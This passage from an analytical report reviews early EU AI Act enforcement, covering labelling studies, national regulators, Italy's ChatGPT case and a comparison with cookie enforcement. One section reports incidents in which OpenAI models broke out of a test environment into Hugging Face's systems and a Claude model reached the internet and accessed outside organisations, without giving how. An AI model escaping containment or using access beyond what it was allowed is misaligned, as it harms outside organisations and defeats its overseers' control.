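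The other 99.97% of developers did not necessarily break the law. Many of their projects are small variations on other people's models or have no duties under the Act, and free open-source models are exempt from some of the documentation. The search also missed developers who met a requirement without naming the Act, and the team excluded non-English pages. The wording of the statements is better evidence than their number, and a sentence that declares compliance gives a reader nothing to check.

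The team did find a few more substantial responses. One company withdrew two old versions of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, partly to prepare for the Act. Others had built compliance checkers and tools that answer questions about the law, an early sign of a market like the one that developed around consent banners.

Outsiders have done little to police the platform. Only 15 discussions alleged a violation, and one user started ten of them. In three cases, other users reported that person as a spammer. The users who alleged violations had neither the scanning software nor the credible threat behind noyb's cookie campaign.

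### Labels on AI-generated content

Since August 2026, providers of generative AI have had to mark its output in a form that software can detect, and deployers have had to disclose deepfakes visibly. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to add the markings. Companies received more detailed instructions for these duties than for most others, but less than a month before the rules started. The Commission approved a code of practice on marking and labelling on 8 July and published guidelines on 20 July (*Watermarking*, 2026).

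For *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) collected 10,722 posts on sensitive topics or with AI-related keywords from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, and experts assessed 500 of them by hand. The platforms had labelled only 33% of the deepfakes that the experts identified. These deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views.

The team also uploaded content from ten popular AI tools. The tools had marked the content as AI-generated with standard signals, such as hidden data in the file, but the platforms labelled only 61% of the uploads. The platforms also commonly removed the signals after upload, which makes the content harder for anyone else to detect later.

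The result is therefore only indirect evidence about the AI Act. Platforms' duty to deal with deepfakes comes mainly from another EU law, the Digital Services Act, which lists labels as one way to reduce risks but does not strictly require them. The AI Act also exempts people who make deepfakes for personal, non-professional purposes, which may cover many of those who post them. No study has yet measured how many providers added markings by the December deadline or how many chatbots tell users that they are machines.

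Labelling seems to be improving. Earlier audits found that most labels came from the people posting the content, while platforms now apply a larger share automatically. In a separate upload test earlier in 2026, YouTube labelled about half of the uploads, TikTok a third and Instagram 14%. The tests used different tools, so the difference from 61% may not all be progress. China and California also have labelling laws, which may account for some of the improvement. Platforms also have a reason to label less, since some studies find that people engage less with content that carries an AI label.

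### Which countries can enforce the Act?

Member states had to name their AI authorities by 2 August 2025. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* reported that most were behind schedule one week before the deadline. In March 2026, the Commission's list of national contact points still covered only eight of the 27 countries, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026).

Countries must name a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, which approves the outside bodies that assess products. By 17 June 2026, nine had named both, 12 had named one or announced plans, and six had named neither, according to the tracking site artificialintelligenceact.eu. All 27 had named the public bodies that protect fundamental rights. Most of those bodies already existed, so governments had less to set up.

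*There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, by the law firm CMS, gave a much more favourable figure and concluded that the member states had complied. The EU list it relied on probably includes many existing regulators of other products, because the number is hard to reconcile with six countries not having chosen any authority.

None of these sources reports how many people the authorities employ or whether they can test an AI system. A country can formally meet its duty to name an authority by giving an existing agency a new title. The European Commission's *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act* warns that the Commission may start legal proceedings against countries that fail to name one. Until a country names an authority, companies there face little risk of being penalized for breaking the bans or the transparency duties, because national regulators do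 most of the enforcement.

### The AI Office's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The AI Office began much faster. It gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

The AI Office's most prominent inquiry concerns two incidents from that summer. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic reported that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and gained access to three outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the AI Office had questioned both companies. The office had found the documents they volunteered insufficient,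 according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report. The questions covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

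The companies' best defence may be that the Act does not apply. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during testing. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers such cases. The people who spoke to Bloomberg suggested that the incidents could still count as a failure to meet the companies' duty to assess risks, even though they happened in internal research.

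Both positions have some support. Lawmakers wanted to let companies experiment before they sell anything, and supervising every test could also slow safety research. But the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and these agents reached real organisations. That wording was probably meant for planned trials, so a court may not apply it to an escape. Much could also depend on whether each model, or an earlier version of it, was already on sale. If the exemption applies, the AI Office would have little power over a stage at which a model can already harm outsiders.

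A formal investigation would only start the process. WhatsApp and LinkedIn spent years arguing over preliminary legal questions under the GDPR, and OpenAI and Anthropic could do the same over the scope of the research exemption. In November, civil society groups urged EU leaders to support full enforcement of the Act (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

### Italy's case against ChatGPT

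Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, has already taken a GDPR case against an AI company from an emergency order to a court judgment. On 20 March 2023, a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. At the end of the month, the Garante ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI made the service unavailable in Italy.

The Garante then listed the measures OpenAI had to take before ChatGPT could return. OpenAI published an explanation of how it used personal data for training, gave Europeans a form to object to that use, and began asking new Italian users for their date of birth. ChatGPT came back on 28 April, though the Garante still wanted a proper age check and a public information campaign.

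These changes were partly substantive. People could use the form to keep their data out of future training, but OpenAI did not have to retrain or withdraw its existing models, and a user could enter a false date of birth. As with consent banners, the form's effect on privacy depended on how many people found and used it.

Much later, in a decision dated 2 November 2024, the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month campaign in the Italian media. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* lists the alleged violations, which included training models without a legal basis, failing to report the March 2023 data breach, having no age verification and failing to run the campaign the Garante had ordered earlier.

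The Court of Rome suspended the decision in March 2025, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), and annulled it on 18 March 2026. The court accepted the first of OpenAI's ten objections and did not need to decide the rest. It held that Italy's regulator, the Garante, had no authority to decide the case, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*. OpenAI had no EU establishment when the investigation began but set one up in Ireland before the Garante reached its decision, which made Ireland's regulator the lead authority under the GDPR's one-stop shop.

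The court did not decide whether OpenAI had a legal basis for training ChatGPT on personal data, which was the question that mattered most to other AI companies. Three years after the ban, they still had no ruling on it from this case. The judgment also suggests that a company can remove a case from a national regulator by opening an office elsewhere in the EU during the investigation. This would not work for general-purpose models under the AI Act, because the Commission supervises them wherever the provider is based.

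### How the early actions compare with cookie enforcement

The cookie campaigns that changed websites made specific demands, targeted faults that outsiders could see, set short deadlines and carried a believable threat. The early AI rules and actions have had these features in different combinations.

| Rule or action | Specific demand | Visible to outsiders | Believable threat | Response so far |
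|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York's bias audits | Yes, but employers judge whether it applies | Partly | No | Few audits, mostly with good results |
| Training-data summaries, to January 2026 | Yes, with a template | Yes | Not yet | None found from six leading providers |
| Marking and labelling of AI content | Yes, with a code and guidelines | Yes | Since August 2026 | Platforms label more, but with large gaps |
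| Italy's 2023 order | Yes, with a list of measures | Mostly | Yes, loss of the Italian market | Changes within a month |
| AI Office's questions | Not so far | No | Yes, but the Act may not apply | No measured change |

Training-data summaries are the most informative case because the template set out exactly what companies had to write and anyone could check whether they had published it, but there was no penalty for not publishing. The large providers' failure to publish summaries resembles the muted response of French websites to the CNIL's 2020 recommendation. A new count of summaries in early 2027 would test whether the AI Office's powers make the same difference as the CNIL's fines.

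The Italian order worked quickly because ChatGPT was offline in Italy until OpenAI complied. The fine didn't create the same pressure, since OpenAI could challenge it while ChatGPT stayed online. The order also came when ChatGPT was four months old and OpenAI had little experience with European regulators. An AI company with more lawyers and more revenue at stake might now ask a court to pause such an order, as TikTok did in Ireland.

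The AI Office's inquiry has prominent targets and wide publicity, two things that also helped the CNIL's fines on Google and Facebook influence other websites. But the CNIL asked for a button that any website could copy, while keeping a capable AI agent inside a test environment is a much harder technical problem. Outsiders also learned of these containment failures largely because the companies disclosed them. If the first cases punish companies mainly for incidents they reported themselves, other companies may become less willing to report theirs.
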